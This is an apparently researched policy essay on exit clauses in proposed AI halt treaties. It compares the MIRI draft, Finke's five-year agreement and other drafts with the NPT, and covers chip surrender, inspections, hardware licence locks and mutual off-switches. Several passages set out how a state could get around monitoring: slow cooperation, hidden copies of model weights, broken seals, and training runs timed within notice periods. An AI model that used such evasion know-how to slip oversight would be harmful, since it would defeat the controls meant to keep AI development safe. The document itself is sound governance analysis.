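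A technical body would track chips and inspect training. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would supervise that body and make the main decisions by consensus.

### Leaving under Article XV

The MIRI agreement would have no end date. Its exit clause, Article XV, copies the NPT's "extraordinary events" grounds almost word for word. Unlike the NPT, it doesn't require the departing state to give its reasons or to notify the other parties and the Security Council. The state notifies only the technical body, which must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Article XV gives the remaining parties no right to be told.

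The notice period is twelve months, compared with three in the NPT. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues cite the Outer Space Treaty, which also requires a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days. They chose the longer period to leave time for the next step, which has no counterpart in the NPT.

During those twelve months, the departing state must help the technical body and the Council's members certify that, after leaving, it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". In particular, it must send all its covered chip clusters to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them under supervision. It must do the same with other assets that could help it build superintelligence, such as equipment for making advanced chips.

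This consequence is fully automatic, because the duty begins with the notice and needs no new vote. It also covers much more than a supplier's right of return, because it includes chips and factories that a state designed and built itself. It may even cover too much, because the draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced. Factories have used that process since about 2011 for chips in cars and household electronics, so a state with a large chip industry could lose much of it by leaving. Article XV does not mention payment, and it leaves unclear whether the state would also have to give up models it has already trained.

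The remaining parties would consider it unlawful for a state that had left to rebuild. Article I allows only parties under supervision to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, and parties would enforce this through export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets a similar condition for sales, but it doesn't claim to prohibit states outside the NPT from owning reactors.

Like the NPT, Article XV requires a state to "give notice" a set time in advance, but does not state that leaving without this notice is void. If the notice period is only a promise, as some lawyers think the NPT's is, a state could leave the AI agreement on one day's notice and escape the duty to surrender its chips, which applies only "during this 12-month period". The agreement could fix this by stating that no withdrawal takes effect until the notice period has ended and the state has surrendered its chips.

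The other weakness is the Council's consensus rule, which has no exception for a member that is leaving. If the United States gave notice, it could refuse to approve any foreign destination for its chips and block a Council finding that it had broken its duty to disable them. The terms would therefore bind smaller states more tightly than the two that own most of the hardware.

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the article. In it, a departing state gives notice to an international agency called the ISIA, which alone oversees the removal of the chips and approves where they go. This would give a departing superpower less control over its own case, at least on paper.

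### Protective Actions

The last paragraph of Article XV keeps a state that has left subject to Article XII, which authorises what the draft calls Protective Actions. Any party may take them against any state, member or not, if there is "credible evidence" that the state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Except in an emergency, the party should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the work with cyber operations, seize chip clusters, or destroy AI hardware by military force.

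Withdrawal alone does not trigger Article XII, so a state that gave up its chips and then left would not face action under it as long as it did no prohibited work. In this respect the draft is milder than Goldschmidt's 2018 scheme, which would treat any notice of withdrawal from the NPT as a threat to the peace.

But a state that has left could easily become a target. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence, so a former member could face an attack for training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, even for translation or customer service. Other governments would not have to argue over a departing state's intentions, which has been a persistent problem for the NPT proposals, because the draft does not take those intentions into account.

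The decision to act needs no vote either, so no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it to protect an ally. Under Article XII, each party decides for itself whether the evidence is credible. A party that acts must keep its action necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians, publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and not seek territory or regime change. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but under the consensus rule the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, the Council also reports on each action to a conference of all the parties, which the paper's version does not require.

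The legal basis for Protective Actions is doubtful. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the speed of the threat may justify acting pre-emptively. But Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Parties would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a state that has left could argue that this promise no longer binds it. Its opponents could reply that, when it joined, it agreed to remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. This is a weak justification for force, because the Charter's ban on the use of force takes priority over other treaties.

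Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 on North Korea as a precedent for the idea that a former party remains exposed, but that was a Security Council decision and it authorised no military action. They support the use of force by citing the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. Iran was a party to the NPT at the time of those attacks, and no treaty had authorised them. The attacks are good evidence that states will attack a programme they fear, but little evidence that other governments would agree in advance to accept such attacks.

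### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties they propose for a departing state "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record of withdrawal provisions". They argue that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal" because if one country leaves to race towards superintelligence, others may follow. They also concede that such barriers are hard to build, since the consequences "did not prove sufficient" to stop North Korea.

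They describe stronger options that they left out of the draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches inside each other's chip clusters, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's.
- Makers could build locks into all new AI chips that require regular approval from several countries. If a state withdrew, the others would stop approving, and its chips would stop working.
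- Parties could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

All three would take effect without the departing state's help, unlike the surrender of chips in Article XV. The authors give little reason for omitting them beyond a preference for "minimal deterrence methods", though immature technology is part of the problem. They expect on-chip controls that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state to take two to five more years to develop.

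They also considered the more drastic step of having all parties scrap their AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a departing state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they thought the world would lose too many safe uses of AI, and that inspection backed by enforcement should be enough. This makes the surrender clause more important, because everything a departing state needs would already be on its territory.

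### A shorter notice and a fixed term

A state's most likely reason for leaving a halt is fear that a cheating party or a country that never joined is about to get ahead. Article XV would be of little use to such a state, because it could leave only by giving up the chips it would need to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from that state's position and proposes nearly the opposite terms.

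Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes a cap on training computation like MIRI's, signed by China and the members of NATO. He also assumes that some countries outside the agreement have a weaker but real ability to develop advanced AI, and that the signatories can't switch off each other's chips. Under these conditions, only concern for their reputations and minor material consequences would keep the great powers complying. A state that saw no lawful way to leave might cheat instead, so he wants the agreement to give states a plausible way to withdraw.

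He proposes that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state that wanted out would therefore not always need to withdraw, because it could wait for the fifth year and refuse to agree to anything. Finke warns that under any fixed term, developers who expect the limits to lapse may spend the final years preparing to race.

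A party could also leave early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the cap before the data centre is finished. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was twelve months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre had taken about four, so he chose four. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements.

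Finke's four-month figure depends on his assumed cap, which is so high that a run at the limit would need roughly the contribution of a whole American frontier data centre. At MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations, a thousand H100s would be enough, and a country could probably install those in much less than four months. Finke acknowledges that a smaller data centre could take less time to build, and that monitoring chips outside the agreement would also change the result. The figure therefore illustrates his method more than it gives negotiators a number they could adopt.

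MIRI's twelve-month notice period protects the remaining parties from the departing state by giving them time to remove its hardware, while Finke's four-month period lets signatories resume work before an outsider overtakes them. Finke attaches no penalty to leaving, and he leaves aside what should happen if the other parties consider a withdrawal illegitimate.

His leniency depends on whether a country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. If none could, he would have no withdrawal clause at all. He supports this by citing the disputes over exits from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The naval treaty is an odd example because, although it had a minimum term of about fourteen years, any party could end it by giving two years' notice without reasons, and Japan did.

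Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not entirely rule out legal withdrawal. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit provision unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But Article 62 allows withdrawal in rare cases after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outside state's unexpected chance to overtake the signatories might qualify. His withdrawal clause is meant for the same event, so a state that faced it might be able to withdraw legally even without the clause, though its right to do so would be much more open to challenge.

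### The compute cap and the conditional treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), the oldest of the four drafts, stays closest to the NPT. It would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 operations, the same starting figure as in MIRI's draft. A party could leave on the same grounds as under the NPT, after giving the UN Secretary-General six months' notice and stating the extraordinary events behind its decision. The draft attaches no consequence to leaving, so the state would keep its chips and no meeting would be required.

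Miotti and Wasil's draft improves on the NPT in one respect, by providing that a withdrawal "will only take effect 6 months after" the Secretary-General receives the notice. Under this wording, a state could not plausibly claim to have left after one day, as North Korea claimed in 2003. MIRI's draft, though much tougher overall, lacks this protection.

Unlike the other three, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not impose a halt at once. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed it in Time in 2024. Countries including at least the United States and China would agree to stop potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. In their version, government AI safety institutes would test models above a computation threshold, and if they found an unacceptable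 risk, the states concerned would have to make sure development paused.

Scholefield and colleagues include no terms on withdrawal, notice or duration. They offer a list of provisions rather than a full treaty text, so they may have meant to leave exit terms to negotiators. If a final treaty also lacked such terms, Article 56 would apply. Even a state that could show an implied right to leave would have to give at least twelve months' notice.

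Exit terms matter more for a conditional treaty than their omission suggests. Members give up little until the institutes raise the alarm, and then they must suddenly give up a great deal, so a state would be most tempted to leave just when the treaty was first supposed to restrain it. The state could hardly call the alarm an unforeseen change of circumstances, since the treaty was written to prepare for it. But under a withdrawal clause like the NPT's, it might well call the alarm an extraordinary event. Drafters who borrow that clause would need to exclude the alarm from the grounds for leaving.

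| | NPT | Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) | MIRI draft (2025) | Five-year agreement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited since 1995 | Not stated | Not stated | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Notice of withdrawal | Three months | Six months | Not stated | Twelve months | Four months |
| Who receives it | All parties and the Security Council | UN Secretary-General | Not stated | Technical body | Not stated |
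| Must the state give reasons? | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| What it must give up | Nothing | Nothing | Not stated | Covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Nothing |
| Exposure after leaving | None under the treaty | None under the treaty | Not stated | Protective Actions if it does prohibited work | None under the agreement |

None of the AI drafts uses the withdrawal model that Finke describes from the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed. Withdrawal from that treaty takes twelve months, and a state involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. A similar rule in an AI treaty would stop a government from leaving during a war, when it might most want a military advantage from AI. It would also make the treaty harder for states with dangerous neighbours to accept.

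### Have governments proposed exit terms?

Researchers and campaigners wrote all four drafts, and none of the drafts cites a government's proposal for how a state should leave an AI halt. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were not worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In mid-2026 Finke wrote that efforts towards an agreement were still at a very early stage, and that even researchers had paid little attention to how one would end. Neither paper covers the second half of 2026, so a government could have proposed exit terms in those months.

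## Which of the nuclear proposals could work in an AI halt treaty?

The negotiators of an AI halt treaty could adopt any of the nuclear proposals at the outset, before any state has a reason to leave, so no party could complain that the others had changed the bargain. The proposals would still have practical problems, because each depends on something outside the treaty text, such as a body that can reach a decision or goods that a supplier can recover. Some of these are easier to arrange for AI chips than for nuclear plants, but nearly all are harder to arrange against the United States or China than against a small state.

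### A review that starts with the notice

A rule that some body must meet when a state gives notice of withdrawal is easy to write, but choosing the body is hard. The United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council of the same two countries would make the main decisions by consensus, so either could also block a decision there about its own withdrawal. A small state could not block such a decision unless one of the two did it on that state's behalf.

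Drafters could bar a departing state from voting on its own case from the day it gives notice. In a council of two, China would then judge the United States alone, or the reverse, and neither would sign such a treaty, so the council would need more members first. Scher and colleagues expect other states with significant power or leverage over AI to join it. A larger council that voted by majority would resemble the IAEA Board, where no member has a veto.

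A halt treaty could also let technical staff make the first decision and require politicians to act if they want to stop it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft already does this for training limits. Its technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would endanger security, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. Under a similar rule, the staff could order a departing state to shut down its chips on the day it gives notice, and the order would stand until the council voted to lift it. If lifting it took consensus, the departing state could not do so alone. Snapback similarly required a vote to stop sanctions from returning rather than a vote to impose them.

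The staff should probably decide only questions of fact, such as whether the chips have stopped. Finke considers having a council of experts decide when AI has become safe enough to relax the limits. He warns that governments may disagree with the experts, see their power as a loss of sovereignty and become less willing to join. Governments would object even more if experts judged their reasons for leaving the treaty.

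A review could achieve more under a halt treaty than under the NPT, because one likely reason for leaving is a suspicion that another state is cheating, which inspectors can check. Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of a violation by another party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the treaty made a withdrawal notice void unless the withdrawing state had first used this procedure, some disputes might end within two weeks without anyone leaving.

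But the council approves challenge inspections by consensus, and the inspected state must also accept the inspectors. The United States or China could therefore refuse an inspection of itself, even though each would suspect the other most. Changing these rules would do more to prevent withdrawals than any deadline for a meeting.

### Taking back chips, and what stays behind

A right of return suits AI chips better than reactors. Chips are not radioactive, and a crew can unplug them and ship them out. They also come from few suppliers, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's description of the industry. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors in a few plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the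 market for the fast memory the chips need. A handful of governments could therefore require the same return clause in nearly every sale. Taiwan would need a special arrangement to take part, because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

For a small country that imports its chips, such a clause would cover almost everything it could use to train an advanced model. That is much better coverage than in Iran's case, where suppliers could claim the reactor and its fuel but not the centrifuges. The country could still refuse to return the chips. Its suppliers could then end deliveries and repairs, but chips take years to wear out, and a training run takes only weeks or months.

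The clause would do little against the United States, whose own companies design the chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could refuse to supply more, but American data centres would keep the chips they already have. The clause also would not cover chips that China makes itself or gets through smugglers. The surrender duty in the MIRI draft avoids this gap because it applies to a state's own chips as well as imported ones, but it works only if the departing state cooperates.

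Nobody can reliably recover a trained model. A model is a file of numbers called weights, and Scher and colleagues estimate that current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state could let inspectors erase its servers while keeping a copy in a safe, and the inspectors could never prove that no copy existed. Researchers would also still know the methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work.

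How much this matters depends on when the halt begins. If the parties stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, a departing state keeps models much like those it had as a member, and still needs many chips to develop more capable ones. Under a conditional treaty, which waits for an alarm, a dangerous model may already exist when the halt begins. A state could leave with a copy and run it on far fewer chips than it needed for training. Scher and colleagues make a related argument for stopping early, which is that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control the running of models as well as their training. A conditional treaty would therefore need rules from the start on who may hold copies of the models that its institutes test.

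### Sanctions that members accept on joining

Snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 because Russia and China had accepted the procedure ten years earlier. States joining a halt treaty could likewise agree in advance that listed penalties begin when any party gives notice and continue until the members vote to suspend them. The parties would not need to go to the Security Council to impose these penalties.

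A notice of withdrawal would be a simpler trigger than the one used for Iran, because it is much harder to dispute whether a state has sent one. Snapback depended on one participant's belief that Iran had broken the deal, and Russia and China still dispute whether the Europeans were entitled to act on that belief. The penalties would be harder to agree on, because there are no suspended sanctions to restore. Negotiators would have to write the whole list in advance, without knowing which states it would apply to.

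Consent on joining does not guarantee cooperation later. After snapback, Russia and China kept the sanctions committee without a chair and blocked its panel of experts. Drafters should therefore choose penalties that willing governments can apply without a committee. For example, the few governments that control chip exports can each refuse licences under their own laws. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests that members ban imports of AI services developed outside the treaty and share access to supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses. A departing state would lose that access at once, which would hurt if its hospitals and companies relied on it.

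These penalties could be severe for a small state. The team argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. That gives the two powers leverage over everyone except each other. The United States already restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so it would have less left to withhold if China gave notice of withdrawal. If the United States gave notice, the other members would have to penalise the country whose companies design most of their chips, and some would probably break their promise to do so.

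Parties could also deposit money in a neutral country and forfeit it if they left. This would solve the enforcement problem, because nobody would have to collect the penalty afterwards. But a government that leaves because it expects superintelligence to make it dominant would be willing to lose almost any deposit.

### Inspection after exit

Some treaty duties continue after a state withdraws. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites the "survival clauses" of investment treaties, which protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a party ends the treaty. A halt treaty could likewise let inspectors stay for ten years after a state withdraws, at every data centre it declared while it was a member. Goldschmidt's dormant agreements would have a similar effect in the nuclear field, but each state would have to sign them separately.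 In a new treaty, every member would accept these continued inspections by joining, and they would also cover chips it made itself.

Inspection rights that continue after withdrawal would be harder to enforce than investors' rights. An investor can take a former party to arbitration and claim damages, and Helfer's notes mention investors who did this after Venezuela left the main arbitration convention. An inspector who is refused entry to a site also has a valid legal claim, but the claim doesn't get the inspector inside.

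The remaining parties would then have to monitor from outside. Scher and colleagues list methods that do not need the host's permission, including satellites, estimates of power consumption, supply-chain tracking and reports from whistleblowers, whom members would offer asylum. The parties would also know from earlier declarations roughly how many chips they had lost track of. These methods should work well for the largest data centres but less well for a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the cluster would need about seven megawatts before cooling, and a state could house it in an ordinary industrial building.

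Watching a state that had left would get harder each year. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued for five years after a state left, about 40 chips could do what once took 10,000. The draft bans the research that produces these improvements, but a state that has left is no longer bound by it.

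Chips that report their own use to inspectors abroad could replace some visits. Scher and colleagues describe this technology, called remote attestation, as at an early stage. They also note that owners could decline to update their chips' built-in software, and a government leaving the treaty would have good reason to do so.

The two large powers are less of an exception here. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort built on its own intelligence services. Each would keep watching the other after an exit, with or without a treaty. A smaller member has much less intelligence capacity and would depend on what those two chose to share.

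### How much training fits into a notice period?

A state with 10,000 H100-class chips could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, roughly 40 per cent of its rated peak, for a total of 4 × 10^18 a second. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, the chips would cost a little over $300 million.

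That run is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft and about twice the size of the training run for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025. The table gives the times for other stocks of chips at the same speed.

| H100-class chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | Nearly 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
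| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These figures are rough. The MIRI draft implies a speed of about 10^15 operations a second for each chip, which would cut the 29 days to about 12. A real project would take longer because of hardware failures, test runs and data preparation, although a state could do much of this work before it gave notice. A run of 10^25 operations is also small by the standards of the largest AI companies in 2026 and is unlikely to produce superintelligence by itself, but it would show that the state had escaped the cap.

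If the treaty had the NPT's three-month notice period, the state could complete three such runs before its withdrawal took effect. Each run would violate the treaty, since the state would still be a party, but that would not physically prevent it. The Security Council took 56 days to meet after the IAEA referred North Korea to it on 12 February 2003. In that time, the first run would have finished and the second would have been almost complete.

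A longer notice period does not help if the chips keep running. In the twelve months allowed by the MIRI draft, the same 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The draft requires the state to remove or disable its clusters during those twelve months but does not say how soon. A state could cooperate slowly, train a model in the meantime and copy it before surrendering its chips at the end.

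The notice period protects the other parties only if the withdrawing state stops its chips on the first day. Drafters could specify that the period begins only when inspectors confirm that they have sealed the state's clusters. Inspectors would cut the power, disconnect the cables that let thousands of chips work on one model, and fit seals that reveal any attempt to reconnect them. A government that gave notice but kept training could therefore not leave the treaty just by waiting.

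Sealing everything would also shut down ordinary AI services that hospitals, banks and public offices may depend on. A milder rule would make the state stop all training but let it keep running existing models under constant inspection. The MIRI draft would already require inspectors to distinguish training from running models. But the state would still have working clusters, and could restart training as soon as it expelled the inspectors.

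Seals alone can only alert the other parties that they have been broken. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals in December 2002 and had restarted its reactor before its withdrawal took effect. If a small state broke the seals on 10,000 chips, the other parties would have less than a month to respond. That may be enough if they have agreed on a response beforehand. The largest American data centres hold more than 100,000 chips of this class, so if the United States broke the seals, the other parties would have only a few days. Moving some of the chips or their connecting equipment to another country on the first day would give them more time, but only if the withdrawing government allowed it.

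### Licences and off-switches in the hardware

Penalties built into the chips would not depend on the departing state's cooperation, whereas the other remedies all require it to let people in, hand something over or leave a seal in place. Under the licensing scheme that Scher and colleagues outline, new chips would contain locks that stopped them from working once other countries withheld their regular approval.

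How well this worked would depend partly on how long each licence lasted. With a seven-day licence, a state with 10,000 chips could still perform 2.4 × 10^24 operations before the chips shut down, more than twice the MIRI limit. The licence would have to expire in less than seven hours to keep a state with 100,000 chips below that limit. But with such short licences, a network failure or a late signature could shut down every service that runs on the chips.

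Drafters would also have to decide how many countries must approve. If every signatory had to agree, any one of them could shut down another's chips by refusing. If one approval were enough, a departing state would need only one ally to keep its chips running. Requiring approval from, say, three of five governments would reduce both dangers, but those five would then hold power over everyone else's computing, and most small states would not be among them.

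Chips that companies have already sold do not contain such locks. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects chips outside the treaty to lose their value gradually as they break down and become obsolete, and so would unlocked chips inside it. Until then, inspectors would have to guard the old chips in person. A state with its own chip factories could also make unlocked chips after it left. China has been trying to build a complete supply chain, and the United States might eventually build one, so a lock would delay both. It could hold back a country that imports all its chips for much longer.

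The mutual off-switch is aimed at these two powers and would let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Of the ideas here, it comes closest to giving each power leverage that the other cannot veto, but it is also the most dangerous.

A government with such a switch could use it in disputes unrelated to AI. In a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, for example, it could threaten to close the data centres that support its rival's banks or armed forces. In a serious crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to act, and so press its own switch first or move chips to a secret site beforehand. The shutdown would be permanent, so neither side could undo a mistake.

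Sabotage is a separate risk. A hostile state, a criminal group or an angry employee could shut down thousands of chips at once by stealing the keys or finding a flaw in the locks. Anyone who could forge approvals could keep a departing state's chips running.

A switch that only paused the chips would be safer than one that destroyed them. The treaty could also require a second signature from a neutral country, or a one-day delay in which the target could object. But each safeguard helps a state that is really leaving the treaty. During a one-day delay, for example, 100,000 chips can perform 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

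Governments could not rely on any of this in 2026. Scher and colleagues listed tamper-resistant locks, remote controls and licensing as subjects for research. They wrote that other methods of deterring withdrawal might need only "a little technological investment", which is hard to reconcile with their estimate that controls that could withstand a capable state would take two to five more years. Finke, writing in mid-2026, hoped that states would build a system in which they hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but he assumed in his analysis that they had not. A treaty signed soon would have to begin with older tools, such as guards and seals, and add locks to new chips later.

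*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a related commitment in software. States would design their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to refuse any action that would breach a chosen treaty. The paper presents this as a self-executing commitment, if the technical and legal obstacles can be overcome. It could help while a state is in the treaty, for example by making an agent refuse to assist with a forbidden training run. It offers little protection once a state leaves, because the state would control its agents and could replace them with ones that follow no treaty.

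### Suspending the right to leave

A treaty could also block withdrawal when leaving would do the most harm. For example, under Article 17 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is a party to an armed conflict when its twelve-month withdrawal notice ends remains bound by the treaty until it is no longer a party to one.

The rule has some support. UNODA's *Treaty overview* records that 122 states voted to adopt the treaty in July 2017, with one against and one abstention, and that it entered into force in January 2021. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia and so a weak source on the drafting, describes the article as a compromise. Most negotiators considered the usual "supreme interests" ground for withdrawal subjective and believed that no security interest could justify using nuclear weapons, but a minority would not accept a withdrawal clause without it. The negotiators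 kept the ground, with the long notice period and the bar on withdrawal during armed conflict as safeguards against arbitrary use.

The model fits a conditional AI treaty best. Members would be free to leave, but no withdrawal could take effect while a halt was in force. As in Article 17, the test should come at the end of the notice period. Otherwise a state that expected a halt could give notice a week before it began and leave during it. In a treaty like MIRI's, where the halt begins at once and has no end date, the same rule would abolish withdrawal. Helfer knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal.

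An AI halt differs from a war in two ways. Governments can usually see whether a state is at war, while a halt would begin because testing institutes had judged a model too dangerous. A state that distrusted the institutes might suspect its rivals of using an alarm to trap it in the treaty. Wars also generally end, but a halt could last for decades if nobody finds a way to make advanced AI safe. A time limit on the ban on withdrawal would help with both problems. For example, the ban could last two years and continue only if most members voted to renew the halt.

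Suspension is a legal consequence, so it would not stop a state that was willing to break the treaty. But it would avoid the kind of ambiguity that has surrounded North Korea's status since 2003, because the state would clearly still be a party and its training runs would clearly be violations. Governments could then apply the penalties for breach without first arguing about whether the exit was valid. Those penalties might be enough to restrain a small state. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, so it provides no evidence on whether such a rule would restrain a great power.

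### Would a hard exit keep states out?

Every measure that makes leaving harder may also make joining less attractive. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, explains that states unsure whether an agreement will suit them in future may give up its benefits altogether, so they usually keep some way of renegotiating, escaping or leaving. The average agreement in her random sample contains a withdrawal clause. Uncertainty about AI is unusually high, and governments have reason to expect to change their minds.

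A hard exit can also appeal to states because it makes it harder for the other members to leave. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods for withdrawal in those whose members had an incentive to cheat. Members of an AI halt treaty would have that incentive, since each would gain by training AI in secret while the others stopped. The finding is about the terms negotiators choose, so it doesn't show whether a harder exit leads more states to join.

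Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested that question on 619 environmental treaties. States were more likely to sign treaties with notice periods longer than twelve months, which suggests that a slower exit need not deter them. But only about two per cent of the treaties had such long periods, so the result rests on few cases. States also preferred withdrawal clauses like those they had signed before. This modestly supports keeping the NPT's familiar wording and adding the new duties to it, as MIRI does.

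The hardest terms would require states to surrender every advanced chip and chip factory, and we can't infer from fisheries and pollution treaties that governments would accept this. Peacock and colleagues note that accepting 24 months' notice is little more of a burden for a state than accepting twelve, but surrendering chips and factories is a different kind of burden.

If Finke is right that a state with no plausible way to leave may cheat, the penalties for leaving should get harsher only as inspection improves. Harsh penalties with weak inspection would encourage states to stay in the treaty and train AI secretly, which is worse for the other members than an open departure. Finke also thinks that states worry less about sovereignty when they believe strongly in the danger. He points to the NPT's inspections, which governments accepted although they had never before given an international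 body so much control.

Benefits could make up for much of what small states would give up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving them supervised computing power, technical help and support with monitoring costs. Most small states have no prospect of building superintelligence, so a duty to surrender their chips on leaving would take away little that they could use against the treaty. The United States and China would give up far more, and each would accept a hard exit only if it believed that the other could not escape either.

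A milder option is an initial waiting period during which no country may withdraw. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and then required a year's notice. Helfer reports Koremenos's finding that such waiting periods are more common where governments doubt whether they or their successors will keep to a policy. Such doubt would be acute in a halt, since an American president could reverse a predecessor's decision. A five-year waiting period would outlast one presidential term and give inspectors time to find and register the chips.

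Drafters could also make it harder for one member to withdraw than for all members to lift the limits together. If inspectors proved that a member was cheating, or that an outsider was about to overtake the members, the treaty could raise or suspend the training cap for all members. A government that feared falling behind would then have an alternative to withdrawal that did not require it to surrender its chips. The members would still have to agree in advance on who decides whether the proof is good enough, and neither the United States nor China is likely to leave that decision to the other.
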